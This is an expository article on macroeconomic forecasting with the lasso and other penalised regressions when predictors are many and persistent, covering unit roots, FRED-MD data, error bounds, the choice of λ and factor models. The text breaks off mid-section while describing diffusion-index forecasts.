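# Forecasting macroeconomic variables with the lasso when predictors are many and persistent

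## Why forecasting from many slow-moving series is hard

Macroeconomic forecasters use available data to predict quantities such as unemployment, inflation and industrial production. Stock and Watson (2006), in *Forecasting with Many Predictors*, recount that time-series forecasters historically used only a handful of predictors, and that anyone who wanted more relied on judgment or on a large structural model of the economy. Statistical agencies now publish hundreds of monthly series. A forecaster who puts all of them into one regression can easily have more predictors than months of data, and least squares, the standard way of fitting a regression, then has no unique solution.

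The lasso (least absolute shrinkage and selection operator) is a regression method that still works when there are many predictors. It shrinks coefficients towards zero and sets many of them to exactly zero, which removes those predictors from the model. Statisticians developed much of its theory for independent observations, such as a random sample of households, but macroeconomic observations depend on earlier ones. This month's unemployment rate is almost the same as last month's, and many series drift for years without returning to an average.

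### The forecasting regression

Suppose it is the end of month n, and a forecaster wants to know the value that a target y will take h months later. The direct approach is a regression of the target on predictors dated h months earlier:

yₜ₊ₕ = α + β₁x₁ₜ + β₂x₂ₜ + … + βₚxₚₜ + εₜ₊ₕ

The target might be the unemployment rate, and the p predictors might include new claims for unemployment benefit, housing starts and interest rates. α is an intercept, the βs are coefficients, and ε is the part of the target that the predictors don't explain. The forecaster estimates α and the βs on past months, then inserts this month's predictor values to get the forecast. Each horizon h has its own regression, whereas the alternative is to fit a one-month-ahead model and run it forward h times. Smeekes and Wijler (2018), in *Macroeconomic forecasting using penalized regression methods*, use this form but divide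 the predictors into a small group that always stays in the model, such as recent values of the target, and a large pool of candidates.

Least squares picks the coefficients with the smallest sum of squared residuals. Each coefficient is estimated with some error, and all p errors enter the forecast. Smeekes and Wijler cite Stock and Watson's result that, for normally distributed predictors, the variance of the least-squares forecast is proportional to p/n, the number of predictors divided by the number of observations.

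Estimation error grows quickly with the number of predictors. With n observations, p independent normal predictors and no intercept, it adds on average a fraction p/(n − p − 1) to the error variance that would remain if the forecaster knew the true coefficients. This fraction is close to p/n when p is small, and grows much faster as p approaches n. With 20 years of monthly data (n = 240), 12 predictors add about 5% to the variance, 121 add 103%, which doubles it, and 220 add more than 1,100%.

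When the number of predictors p exceeds the number of observations n, least squares has no unique solution. With 121 predictors and ten years of monthly data (120 observations), infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the past perfectly but give different forecasts. The forecaster needs a further restriction to choose among them.

### Penalties on the coefficients

One family of restrictions adds a penalty on large coefficients. The forecaster chooses α and the βs to minimise

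(1/n) Σ (yₜ₊ₕ − α − β₁x₁ₜ − … − βₚxₚₜ)² + penalty

where the sum runs over the n months in the sample and the intercept α carries no penalty. The methods differ only in the second term.

- Ridge regression, which Hoerl and Kennard introduced in 1970, uses the sum of squared coefficients: λ Σ βⱼ².
- The lasso uses the sum of absolute coefficients: λ Σ |βⱼ|. Tibshirani introduced it in *Regression Shrinkage and Selection* (1996).
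- The elastic net, which Zou and Hastie proposed in 2005, mixes the two: λ [a Σ |βⱼ| + (1 − a) Σ βⱼ²], with a between 0 and 1.
- The adaptive lasso, due to Zou in 2006, gives each coefficient its own weight: λ Σ |βⱼ|/|bⱼ|, where bⱼ is a first-round estimate from least squares or ridge regression. A predictor that looked unimportant in the first round faces a heavier penalty in the second.

The tuning parameter is λ. At λ = 0, all four methods reduce to least squares, and as λ grows, the coefficients shrink. In the lasso, a larger λ generally leaves fewer predictors with nonzero coefficients.

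A small example shows why the lasso produces exact zeros and ridge regression does not. Suppose there are three predictors, uncorrelated in the sample, each with mean zero and variance one, and that least squares gives them coefficients of 0.8, −0.3 and 0.1. With uncorrelated predictors the minimisation splits into a separate problem for each coefficient. For the lasso, the task is to minimise

(β̂ⱼ − βⱼ)² + λ|βⱼ|

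where β̂ⱼ is the least-squares value. The first term pulls βⱼ towards β̂ⱼ and the second pulls it towards zero. Setting the derivative to zero gives a simple rule: move the least-squares coefficient towards zero by λ/2, and stop if it gets there. With λ = 0.4 the move is 0.2. The 0.8 becomes 0.6, the −0.3 becomes −0.1, and the 0.1 becomes exactly 0, because it was smaller than 0.2 to begin with. Statisticians call this rule soft thresholding. As *Regression Shrinkage and Selection* points out, it has the same form as a rule that Donoho and Johnstone had proposed for wavelets, a tool of signal processing.

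For ridge regression the same calculation gives β̂ⱼ/(1 + λ). Dividing by 1.4 makes every coefficient smaller but can never make one zero.

| Method | λ | First coefficient | Second coefficient | Third coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0 | 0.8 | −0.3 | 0.1 |
| Ridge regression | 0.4 | 0.57 | −0.21 | 0.07 |
| Lasso | 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0 |
| Elastic net, a = 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.58 | −0.17 | 0 |
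| Adaptive lasso | 0.4 | 0.55 | 0 | 0 |
| Adaptive lasso | 0.1 | 0.74 | −0.13 | 0 |

A given λ has a different effect under each penalty, so the rows with λ = 0.4 are not directly comparable. The last row gives a more useful comparison with the lasso. Both methods keep the first two predictors and drop the third, but the lasso takes 0.2 off the largest coefficient while the adaptive lasso takes off only 0.06. The adaptive lasso's weights leave large coefficients nearly intact but penalize small ones more heavily, even when their true values are not zero. *Beyond the Oracle Property* (2025) examines this problem for slow-moving predictors and derives how fast a true coefficient can shrink towards zero, as the sample grows, before the adaptive lasso stops detecting it.

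Real predictors are correlated, so the problem no longer splits into a separate problem for each coefficient, and the solution has no formula. Software instead cycles through the coefficients, adjusting one at a time while holding the others fixed, until they stop changing. For the lasso, each adjustment is a soft threshold.

The forecaster still has to choose λ. A common method is cross-validation, which holds back part of the sample, fits the model on the rest for many values of λ, and keeps the value that best predicts the held-back part. Smeekes and Wijler fit on the first two-thirds of the sample, try 100 values of λ, and score each on the final third, so the model is scored only on data later than the data used to fit it. *On LASSO for High Dimensional Predictive Regression* (Mei and Shi, 2022) cuts the sample into ten consecutive blocks and holds back each in turn. This uses more of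 the data for scoring, but the model that predicts an early block is fitted mostly on later months.

The example gave every predictor a variance of one, which hid a problem with units. If a statistician re-records a predictor in dollars instead of millions of dollars, its coefficient becomes a million times smaller, and so does the penalty on it. The plain lasso, which leaves predictors in their original units, is then much more likely to keep that predictor, even though nothing about the economy has changed. The standardised lasso, the default in the widely used R package glmnet, replaces the penalty with λ Σ σ̂ⱼ|βⱼ|, where σ̂ⱼ is the standard deviation of predictor j in the sample, so the units cancel. The choice matters in macroeconomics because the standard deviations of the untransformed series in the US data that Mei and Shi use range from about 0.01 to more than a million.

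The adaptive lasso partly avoids the same problem by penalising each coefficient βⱼ relative to an initial estimate bⱼ. If bⱼ comes from least squares, multiplying a predictor by 1,000 divides both βⱼ and bⱼ by 1,000, so their ratio does not change. *Detecting Sparse Cointegration* (2025) relies on this property to apply the adaptive lasso to drifting series without standardising them first. But least squares cannot provide the bⱼ when there are more predictors than observations. Ridge regression can, but its estimates depend on the predictors' units.

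### Series that drift

A series is stationary if its mean, its variance and its correlation with its own past stay the same over time. Average weekly hours in US manufacturing are fairly close to stationary. They rise in booms and fall in recessions but keep returning to roughly the same level.

The simplest model of a series that depends on its own past is the first-order autoregression, xₜ = ρxₜ₋₁ + eₜ, in which each value is a fraction ρ of the previous one plus a new shock e. After k months, a fraction ρᵏ of a shock remains. A shock takes one month to halve if ρ is 0.5, and between six and seven months if ρ is 0.9.

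When ρ = 1, the shock never fades, and the series has a unit root. Its current value is its starting value plus the sum of every shock since, and its variance grows each month. The usual example is a stock-price index such as the S&P 500, in logarithms. Its level has no tendency to return to earlier values, but its monthly changes are stationary. A unit-root series whose shocks are independent of one another is a random walk.

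US unemployment shows how hard it can be to tell a stationary series from one with a unit root. Mei and Shi fit a first-order autoregression to the monthly rate from January 1960 to December 2019 and get a coefficient of 0.995. If that estimate is exact, a shock takes about 138 months, or eleven and a half years, to halve (ln 0.5 / ln 0.995). With a coefficient of 0.99 the half-life would be 69 months, and with a coefficient of 1 it would be infinite. The textbook standard error for a stationary autoregression of this length is about 0.004, and even that formula is unreliable so near to one, so 720 months of data are not enough to determine whether unemployment has a unit root. It cannot literally have one, since a percentage has to stay between 0 and 100, but this hardly matters for a forecast a few months ahead. Over these six decades the rate stayed between 3.4% and 10.8%.

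Econometricians say that a series in this grey area has a local unit root, meaning that its autoregressive coefficient is so close to one that the sample cannot distinguish it from a unit root. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Cointegrated Regressors*, write the coefficient ρ as 1 + c/n, where c is a fixed number and n is the sample size. With n = 720, a c of −3.6 gives the 0.995 of US unemployment. Letting ρ approach one as n grows is a mathematical device that keeps the theory in the range where the sample is uninformative. If ρ stayed fixed at 0.995 while n went to infinity, the data would eventually show that the series is stationary, and the theory would describe a situation that no forecaster is in. Below, "persistent series" means series with either a unit root or a local unit root.

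Persistence makes regression difficult because it leaves little independent information. Six decades of monthly unemployment data contain 720 observations but span only about five half-lives. Two unrelated series that each make a few long swings can easily move together by chance, and a regression of one on the other will then appear to show a strong relationship. Chen and Wang (2026), in *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting*, repeat the standard warning that regressions among unrelated series with unit roots may be spurious in this way. A forecaster with a hundred or more candidate predictors has many chances to mistake a coincidence for a real relationship.

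Testing each predictor for a unit root and separating the stationary ones from the rest does not solve this problem. Mei and Shi point out that these tests have little power in samples of realistic length and that the mistakes accumulate over many tests. If all 121 of their predictors had unit roots, tests at the 5% level would misclassify about six as stationary on average.

Some persistent series also move together for good reasons. Two or more series with unit roots are cointegrated if some combination of them is stationary, which happens when they share a trend. Interest rates are a convenient example. The federal funds rate (the overnight rate that the US central bank steers) and the yield on ten-year Treasury bonds have each wandered over decades. The gap between them, which traders call the term spread, widens and narrows but keeps coming back. In the notation of Chen and colleagues,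 one series equals a multiple of the other plus a stationary remainder:

xᵃₜ = A xᵇₜ + vₜ

Here xᵃ is the ten-year yield, xᵇ is the federal funds rate, A is 1, and v is the spread. The spread can help forecast a target even when neither rate is much use alone, but a forecaster who does not know that the two rates move together over the long run may miss it.

### The data and the yardsticks

Much of the evidence comes from one database, which McCracken and Ng describe in *FRED-MD* (2015). They worked with the data desk of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis to assemble 134 monthly US series, starting in January 1959, and made them free to download. They wanted to spare researchers the work of splicing discontinued series and tracking revisions, and to let them compare results on the same data. The collection changes slowly as old series end and new ones appear. The official file had 126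 series as of April 2026, according to the documentation of the forecasting software package macroforecast (*FRED-MD*, 2026). The bank publishes a new version every month and keeps old versions going back to August 1999 on its page *FRED-MD and FRED-QD*.

Each series has a code from 1 to 7 for a suggested way to make it stationary. In the table below, Δ means the change from the previous month and Δ² the change in that change. The last column shows how many of the 121 predictors that Mei and Shi took from the database have each code.

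| Code | Transformation | Example | Number of predictors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Ten-year yield minus federal funds rate | 10 |
| 2 | Δx | Federal funds rate | 17 |
| 3 | Δ²x | None in the sample | 0 |
| 4 | log x | Housing starts | 10 |
| 5 | Δ log x | Industrial production | 50 |
| 6 | Δ² log x | Consumer price index | 33 |
| 7 | Δ(xₜ/xₜ₋₁ − 1) | Non-borrowed bank reserves | 1 |

The change in a logarithm is close to a percentage change, so code 5 turns the index of industrial production into its monthly growth rate. Code 6 turns the price index into the change in monthly inflation. The unemployment rate has code 2, which treats it as a series with a unit root. macroforecast lists code 2 for both the federal funds rate and the ten-year yield but code 1 for the spread between them, which treats the two rates as cointegrated.

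These codes are suggestions, and specialists do not always agree on them. McCracken and Ng (2020) built FRED-QD, a quarterly companion to the database, and looked for series where unit-root tests pointed to a different code from the one in common use. They found that the choice of codes can contribute substantially to forecast accuracy.

A forecaster can also compress the whole database into a few factors before running any regression. A factor is a weighted average of many series, usually a principal component, that captures their common movement. Stock and Watson showed how to forecast from these factors instead of the individual series in their 2002 paper *Forecasting Using Principal Components From a Large Number of Predictors*.

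To compare methods, researchers run an out-of-sample test. They fit each method on data up to some past month, forecast the target h months later, record the error, move forward one month and repeat. Many studies use a rolling window, which drops the oldest month each time a new one comes in, so that the model always learns from, say, the latest 20 years. The usual summary is the root mean squared prediction error (RMSPE), the square root of the average squared forecast error:

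RMSPE = √[ average of (yₜ₊ₕ − ŷₜ₊ₕ)² ]

where ŷ is the forecast. It is in the units of the target, so for the unemployment rate it is in percentage points. Because the errors enter as squares, a few large misses, in a recession for example, can dominate the figure.

Agencies revise their figures for months or years after the first release, and most studies use the revised figures, which forecasters would not have had at the time. This usually makes an out-of-sample test easier than real forecasting. Chen and Wang acknowledge this limitation in their own comparison on US data. A stricter test could use the old versions of FRED-MD, but it would take more work.

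An RMSPE means little without something to compare it with, and two simple benchmarks recur. The random walk with drift takes the latest value and adds the average monthly change in the sample, once for each month ahead:

ŷₙ₊ₕ = yₙ + (h/n)(yₙ − y₀)

Leaving out the drift gives an even simpler forecast, that nothing will change. The second benchmark, the autoregression, is a regression of the target on its own recent values:

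ŷₙ₊ₕ = π₀ + π₁yₙ + π₂yₙ₋₁ + … + πₖyₙ₋ₖ₊₁

where least squares supplies the πs. Mei and Shi choose the number of lags k with the Bayesian information criterion, a formula that rewards a close fit and charges for each extra coefficient. Neither benchmark uses any predictor except the target's own past.

Simple benchmarks are hard to beat when the target is persistent. In Mei and Shi's test on 1990–2019 with 20-year windows, the random walk with drift had a root mean squared prediction error (RMSPE) of 0.154 percentage points for unemployment one month ahead and 0.306 three months ahead. The government publishes the rate to one decimal place, so the typical one-month error is about one and a half times the smallest change the published rate can show. To do better, a method with 121 predictors must reduce this small error by more than its own estimation error adds.

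Forecasters disagree mainly about two choices. The first is whether to select a few predictors or combine them all. The lasso suits a sparse true model, in which only a few predictors have non-zero coefficients, while factors and ridge regression suit a dense one, in which almost every predictor contributes a little. Smeekes and Wijler note the apparent contradiction that methods built on each assumption have forecast the same kinds of data well.

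The other choice is whether to difference the series or keep them in levels (as published). Following the suggested codes means differencing 101 of the 121 predictors in Mei and Shi's sample. Differencing removes the drift and much of the risk of spurious regression, but it can also discard information about the long run. Chen and Wang warn that a model in differences alone generally leaves out the tendency of cointegrated series to move back towards each other.

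## The case for selecting a few predictors with the lasso

The lasso's main advantage in forecasting is that the predictors it drops add no estimation error, but its shrinkage biases the coefficients of the predictors it keeps.

Suppose 121 predictors are uncorrelated in the sample, and each least-squares coefficient has an error variance of one unit. Least squares then adds 121 units of error. Suppose also that the lasso moves every coefficient towards zero by two standard errors, stopping at zero. A predictor whose true coefficient is zero then adds only about 0.012 units, because its estimate is rarely more than two standard errors from zero. A predictor with a large true coefficient adds 5 units, 1 from estimation noise and 4 from bias. If 5 of the 121 predictors have large coefficients and the rest are irrelevant, the lasso adds about 26 units in total. The oracle estimator, which applies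 least squares to only the five relevant predictors as if the forecaster knew them, adds 5. With this amount of shrinkage, the lasso beats least squares as long as no more than 23 predictors have large coefficients and the rest are irrelevant, so the argument for it depends on sparsity.

A short list of predictors is also easier to interpret. Wijler (2021) makes this point in *High-dimensional time series analysis* about models meant to describe relationships in the data, but a short list helps forecasters too. If the forecast for unemployment jumps, they can check which of eight predictors moved. Kock and Callot (2013) note in *Oracle Inequalities for High Dimensional Vector Autoregressions* that because the lasso can work with fewer observations than predictors, a forecaster can drop old data and fit the model to the latest 10 or 20 years.

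### Computing the lasso

Software usually fits the lasso by coordinate descent, which adjusts one coefficient at a time, as described earlier. *Autotune* (Sadhukhan, Wilms and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps. All coefficients start at zero. For each predictor in turn, the software uses the current coefficients to subtract the other predictors' contributions from the target. It then regresses the remainder on that predictor and soft-thresholds the resulting coefficient by λ/2.

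Suppose two predictors have variance one and a correlation of 0.5, their covariances with the target are 0.8 and 0.6, and λ is 0.4. The first coefficient moves from 0 to 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The first predictor now explains part of what the second could explain, so the second regression gives 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, which shrinks to 0.1. Repeating the first regression gives 0.75, which shrinks to 0.55. After a few more rounds, the coefficients settle at 0.533 and 0.133.

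Software usually solves the problem for a whole grid of λ values. It starts at the smallest λ that sets every coefficient to zero, then lowers λ in steps, using each solution as the starting point for the next. The results form a path:

| λ | First coefficient | Second coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.400 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.533 | 0.133 |
| 0 (least squares) | 0.667 | 0.267 |

The second predictor would enter the model at λ = 1.2 if it were the only candidate, but here it enters only once λ falls below 0.8, because the first predictor already accounts for part of its relationship with the target. The same effect keeps the lasso from selecting many near-duplicate predictors.

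### A bound on the error

The main theoretical argument for the lasso is a bound on its error that holds even when predictors outnumber observations. Write s for the number of relevant predictors, those whose true coefficients are not zero. Define the prediction error as the average squared gap, over the sample, between the lasso's fitted values and the values that the true coefficients would give. Mei and Shi state the result in this form. If

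λ ≥ 4 × maxⱼ |(1/n) Σ xⱼₜ εₜ₊ₕ|

then

prediction error ≤ 4λ²s/κ  and  Σ |β̂ⱼ − βⱼ| ≤ 4λs/κ

where β̂ⱼ is now the lasso estimate and κ is the restricted eigenvalue, explained below. The bound involves no probability. It holds in every sample that meets the condition on λ and has a positive κ.

The condition on λ requires the penalty to be large enough to outweigh the largest chance correlation between a predictor and the errors ε. The errors are unrelated to the predictors in the long run, but in a finite sample some predictor will correlate with them by chance. Econometricians call a limit on the largest such correlation a deviation bound.

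The restricted eigenvalue κ measures how well the data can tell predictors apart. Take any set of weights δ on the predictors. If the weighted sum Σ δⱼxⱼₜ barely varies over the sample, the forecaster can add δ to the coefficients without changing the fit much, so the data can't determine the coefficients. Least squares needs every such sum to vary, which is impossible when p exceeds n. The lasso needs it only for weights concentrated on a few predictors: κ is the smallest value of

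(1/n) Σₜ (Σⱼ δⱼxⱼₜ)² / Σⱼ δⱼ²

over all weights for which some group of at most s predictors carries at least a quarter of the total absolute weight. Two predictors with variance one and a correlation of 0.99 are enough to push κ down to 0.01 or less, which makes the bound on the prediction error at least 100 times as large as it would be with κ = 1.

The proof shows why only concentrated weights matter. Let δⱼ = β̂ⱼ − βⱼ be the lasso's error on coefficient j. Because the lasso minimises its objective, the objective is no larger at the estimates than at the true coefficients. Expanding both sides, and using the condition on λ to limit the chance-correlation term, gives

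prediction error + (λ/2) Σ_irrelevant |δⱼ| ≤ (3λ/2) Σ_relevant |δⱼ|

The prediction error can't be negative, so the errors on the irrelevant coefficients add up to at most three times the errors on the relevant ones, however many irrelevant predictors there are. The errors are therefore in the set of weights over which κ is defined, so Σ_relevant |δⱼ| is at most √(s × prediction error / κ). Substituting this into the inequality gives a prediction error of at most 9λ²s/(4κ), slightly tighter than the stated bound.

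For independent data with thin-tailed errors, the largest chance correlation is roughly proportional to √(log p / n). If λ is set in proportion to this correlation and κ is bounded away from zero, the lasso's prediction error is of order s log p / n and its total coefficient error is of order s√(log p / n). Uematsu and Tanaka (2015), in *Macroeconomic Forecasting and Variable Selection with a Very Large Number of Predictors*, compare this prediction error with that of least squares on the s relevant predictors alone, which is of order s/n. The extra factor of log p comes from not knowing which predictors are relevant. Going from 121 candidates to 1,210 raises log p from 4.8 to 7.1, so the bound on the prediction error rises by only 48% if κ stays the same.

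The bound is much less useful for estimating the size of the error. With 240 months of data, 121 independent predictors with variance one, 5 of them relevant, and errors with variance one, the largest chance correlation stays below 0.2 in about four samples out of five, so λ has to be around 0.8. Even with κ at its maximum of 1, the bound is 4 × 0.64 × 5 = 12.8, almost thirteen times the variance of the errors. The theory describes how the lasso's error depends on s, p and n, but a forecaster can't use it to work out how accurate the next forecast will be.

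### Extending the bound to stationary time series

The bound does not require independent observations. Independence only makes it easier to show that a moderate λ exceeds the largest chance correlation and that κ is not close to zero. Both are harder to show for time series, because neighbouring months carry overlapping information.

Kock and Callot did this for vector autoregressions, in which each of several series depends on past values of all of them. Uematsu and Tanaka covered other linear processes. Medeiros and Mendes, in *ℓ1-Regularization of High-Dimensional Time-Series Models with Flexible Innovations*, focused on the adaptive lasso and on errors whose variance changes over time. Wong, Li and Tewari (2017), in *Lasso Guarantees for β-Mixing Heavy Tailed Time Series*, assumed no particular model. The table gives the year of each journal version.

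| Work | Dependence over time | Tails | Variance of the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kock and Callot (2015) | Stationary vector autoregression | Normal | Constant |
| Medeiros and Mendes (2016) | Weakly stationary series, with errors that past data cannot predict | Heavy, with a finite number of moments | May change over time, as in GARCH models |
| Uematsu and Tanaka (2019) | Stationary linear processes | Normal, or about as thin | Constant |
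| Wong and colleagues (2020) | Strictly stationary series whose dependence fades exponentially | Can be heavier than exponential, but not as heavy as a power law | May change, if the series still meets the other two conditions |

GARCH models describe series in which calm and turbulent periods alternate, as in financial markets. A distribution has k finite moments if the average of |x|ᵏ is finite, so fewer finite moments mean more frequent extreme values.

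Kock and Callot's theoretical result is far from practice. Their proof uses a value of λ that depends on high powers of the logarithms of the sample size and the number of series. With 121 series, one lag, 240 months and all variances equal to one, their formula gives a λ of about 640, but any λ above 1 sets every coefficient to zero in their version of the lasso. They also proved that, for a model of fixed size, the estimates converge to the true coefficients as the series become more persistent, provided the largest root approaches one more slowly than 1 − n^(−1/4). With 720 months that expression is about 0.81, while the autoregressive coefficient of US unemployment is 0.995. None of the four papers covers unit roots, which need different bounds.

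Heavy tails limit how many candidates a forecaster can consider, because one extreme month can create a large chance correlation. In Medeiros and Mendes's example with GARCH errors, the candidates can outnumber the observations only if the predictors and errors have more than six finite moments. Their simulations are harsher, with errors that lack even a finite fifth moment and up to 1,000 candidates for as few as 50 observations. With 300 or more observations, the adaptive lasso still kept all the relevant predictors almost every time. With 50 or 100, its performance worsened as the number of relevant predictors rose from 5 to 20.

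Wong and colleagues wanted to avoid assuming a vector autoregression because the assumption can fail when a series is missing. If 122 series follow a vector autoregression and the forecaster has data on only 121 of them, those 121 generally don't follow one with a finite number of lags. Their bound instead applies to the best linear forecast from the available predictors, provided that this forecast is sparse. The bound has the same rate as for independent data, but stronger dependence raises the sample size it requires and lowers the probability that it holds.

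Uematsu and Tanaka also tested the lasso with far more predictors than observations. They forecast quarterly US GDP growth from 117 monthly series in FRED-MD, transformed to be stationary, with eight lags of each. That gave 1,045 coefficients to estimate from at most 227 quarters. For forecasts over 2000–2016 that used data up to the last month of the quarter being forecast, the lasso's mean squared error was 44% below that of an autoregression with four lags. One quarter ahead it was 21% below, but at longer horizons it was 15% to 34% above.

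The lasso also beat a factor model in forecasts of the current quarter, though mainly from 2008 onwards. From 2000 to 2007, the factor model did better when one or two months of the quarter's data were missing. These results support using the lasso for very short horizons, more strongly in a crisis than in calm years.

### Accurate forecasts without correct selection

When predictors are correlated, different sets of them can give almost the same forecast, so the lasso can have a small prediction error without selecting the relevant predictors.

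Screening means keeping every relevant predictor, but perhaps some irrelevant ones too. It requires that no relevant coefficient be too close to zero. The bound on the total coefficient error is 4λs/κ, so the lasso cannot set to zero any coefficient larger than that in absolute value. Kock and Callot prove a version of this result for vector autoregressions. The requirement is demanding, since economic theory gives little reason to expect a gap between zero and the smallest useful coefficient.

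Selecting exactly the relevant predictors requires more. Zhao and Yu named the extra requirement the irrepresentable condition in 2006. Regress each irrelevant predictor k on all the relevant ones, and call the coefficients γₖⱼ. The condition is that, for every irrelevant predictor,

|Σⱼ γₖⱼ × sign(βⱼ)| < 1

where the sum runs over the relevant predictors and sign(βⱼ) is +1 or −1. In other words, the relevant predictors must not reproduce an irrelevant one too well.

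Suppose two uncorrelated predictors each have a true coefficient of 1, an irrelevant third has a correlation of 0.6 with each of them, and all three have variance 1. The condition fails because its sum is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2. Even with unlimited data, the irrelevant predictor enters the model first, at λ = 2.4, because its covariance with the target is 1.2, while each relevant predictor's is 1. The relevant predictors enter at λ = 1.4, and the irrelevant one stays in the model for every smaller positive λ. At λ = 0.2 the coefficients are 0.86, 0.86 and 0.07. The selection is still wrong, but the prediction error is only 0.02, about 1% of the variance that the predictors can explain.

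Macroeconomic data make such failures likely. FRED-MD contains total industrial production and the output of several industry groups that make it up. Medeiros and Mendes note that highly correlated predictors easily violate the condition, which is one reason they prefer the adaptive lasso. In the example, the adaptive lasso's second round would penalise the irrelevant predictor heavily because its first-round coefficient is only 0.07. Medeiros and Mendes prove that the adaptive lasso selects the correct predictors as the sample grows, provided the first-round estimates are good enough and the relevant coefficients are not too small.

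Selecting the correct predictors may not matter much for forecasting. Uematsu and Tanaka prove that the lasso and two penalties designed for better selection, SCAD and MCP, have prediction errors of the same order. In their test on current-quarter GDP, with all the quarter's monthly data available, the lasso's mean squared error was 0.56 of the autoregression's, compared with 0.59 for SCAD and 0.58 for MCP. The selected predictors explain where a forecast came from, but they are weak evidence about what drives the economy.

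### Choosing λ with time-ordered data

The theory gives only the order of magnitude of λ, which depends on the unknown variance of the errors, so forecasters choose λ from the data.

Information criteria need only one pass along the path of solutions. For each λ, the forecaster computes

n log(RSS/n) + c × k

where RSS is the sum of squared residuals and k is the number of non-zero coefficients. The λ with the lowest value wins. The charge c is 2 in the Akaike criterion (AIC) and log n in the Bayesian criterion (BIC), so with 240 months the BIC charges 5.5 per coefficient and picks smaller models.

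These criteria can break down when predictors outnumber observations. As λ approaches zero, the model can fit the past almost perfectly, so log(RSS/n) falls without limit while the penalty for model size stays finite. A forecaster therefore has to rule out very small values of λ in advance. Sadhukhan and colleagues give an example with 80 observations and 750 predictors in which both criteria chose models that were too large. Medeiros and Mendes, however, found the BIC faster and more accurate than cross-validation for the adaptive lasso. Both results come from specific designs, so neither settles how well the criteria work on macroeconomic data.

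Cross-validation measures forecast accuracy directly. With time series, the held-back observations should form consecutive blocks, because a randomly chosen month closely resembles the months on either side of it. Mei and Shi hold back each block in turn, but the model is still fitted to months just before and after the block. If the series are persistent, this can overstate how accurately the model would forecast in practice.

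Sadhukhan and colleagues describe a version of cross-validation that never uses later data to predict earlier data. With 240 months, the forecaster could cut the sample into ten blocks of 24, fit the first model to blocks 1 to 5 to predict block 6, fit the next to blocks 1 to 6 to predict block 7, and so on up to block 10. This is slow because the forecaster has to fit each of the five models for every λ on the grid. The early models also use only about half the sample. Since the best λ is roughly proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of months, the best value for 120 months is about 1.4 times the best value for 240.

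Smeekes and Wijler choose the penalty λ by validation on the last third of the sample. This is simpler, but it makes λ depend on a single stretch of history. With 240 months of data, that stretch is 80 months long and may contain one recession or none.

Some statisticians try to choose λ without held-back data. *Piecewise Constant Hazard Estimation with the Fused Lasso* (2024), which concerns the timing of events and not macroeconomic series, reports that several versions of cross-validation gave extremely bad results in simulations with dependent data. It instead approximates the distribution of the largest chance correlation and bases λ on a high quantile, such as the 90% quantile, an approach aimed directly at the deviation bound.

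Sadhukhan and colleagues propose autotune, which alternates between estimating the error variance and updating λ to match. In their simulations of vector autoregressions, it was 60 to 200 times faster than time-series cross-validation. It was also more accurate when the predictors explained little of the target, which is common in macroeconomics. However, it relies on a few predictors providing most of the predictive power, so it is riskier if the true model is dense.

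### Penalising all lags of a series together

The ordinary lasso treats last month's housing starts and those of the month before as unrelated predictors, and it may keep one lag and drop the adjacent ones more or less by chance. Each lag also has its own coefficient, so the number of coefficients grows quickly. *Machine Learning Time Series Regressions With an Application to Nowcasting* (Babii, Ghysels and Striaukas, 2020) gives the example of forecasting quarterly GDP growth from 35 monthly series over the previous four quarters. That requires estimating 35 × 12 = 420 coefficients from fewer than 300 quarters of post-war data.

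Their solution, which the *Journal of Business & Economic Statistics* published in 2022, is to put all lags of one series into a group and use the sparse-group lasso. Simon, Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani had introduced this method in 2013. Up to a constant factor, its penalty is

λ [a Σⱼ |βⱼ| + (1 − a) Σ_groups √(sum of βⱼ² within the group)]

The penalty is the lasso when a = 1 and the group lasso, which keeps or drops each series with all its lags, when a = 0. Values in between can drop whole series and individual lags of the series that remain.

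Because of the square root, the group penalty is smaller when an effect is spread over several lags. Suppose a series affects GDP with a total coefficient of 0.9. The lasso penalty is 0.9λ whether the effect falls on one lag or is split into 0.3 on each of three lags. The group penalty is 0.9λ for one lag but only 0.52λ for three. A series still enters the model only if its lags jointly predict the target well enough.

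Babii and colleagues reduce the number of coefficients further by making the lag coefficients of each series follow a smooth curve, so that three or four numbers can describe the coefficients on twelve monthly lags. The curve helps if the effect of a series changes gradually from month to month, but it can miss an effect concentrated in a single month.

Their theory also relaxes some of the earlier conditions. It covers stationary series with power-law tails. The predictors need slightly more than four finite moments, and if they have enough, the errors need only slightly more than two. The true coefficients need not be exactly zero, as long as a few predictors approximate the best forecast well. In their application to US GDP growth, the current-quarter forecasts were at least as good as those of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, both with the bank's own predictors and with a larger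 set that included measures of newspaper coverage.

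## The case for combining all predictors with factors or ridge regression

Macroeconomic series tend to rise and fall together. In a recession, employment, production and sales usually drop within a few months of one another, so each series is partly a noisy measurement of the same underlying movement. A forecaster who keeps five series discards the other measurements. The case for dense methods is that averaging the series loses little information and cancels much of the noise.

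Suppose each of 100 series is the sum of a common factor f and its own independent noise, both with variance one. A single series explains 50% of the variance of f. The average of five series explains 83%, the average of ten 91%, and the average of all 100 explains 99%. A regression of f on all the series would give each one a coefficient of 1/101, or about 0.01. One average summarises the 100 series, so the model is simple even though it is not at all sparse.

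The argument holds only if the noise is close to independent across series. If every pair of noise terms had a correlation of 0.2, the noise in the average of 100 series would have a variance of 0.21 instead of 0.01, and adding more series could not bring it below 0.2.

### The diffusion-index forecast

The standard way to forecast from factors comes from Stock and Watson's *Macroeconomic Forecasting Using Diffusion Indexes* (2002). They used 215 monthly US series from 1959 to 1998 and followed five steps.

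1. **Transform.** They took logarithms of most series that were not already rates or percentages, and differenced most series to make them stationary.
2. **Standardise.** They gave every series a mean of zero and a variance of one, so that the units would not affect the factors. They treated values more than ten interquartile ranges from the median as missing.
3. **Extract principal components.** The first component is the weighted sum of the series with the largest variance, among all weights whose squares add up to one. The second has the largest variance among weighted sums uncorrelated with the first, and so on. For series with gaps, they filled in the values that the current components implied, recomputed the components, and repeated.
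4. **Regress.** They regressed the target on the components and on its own recent values.
5. **Forecast.** They inserted the latest values into the estimated regression.

The regression in the fourth step is

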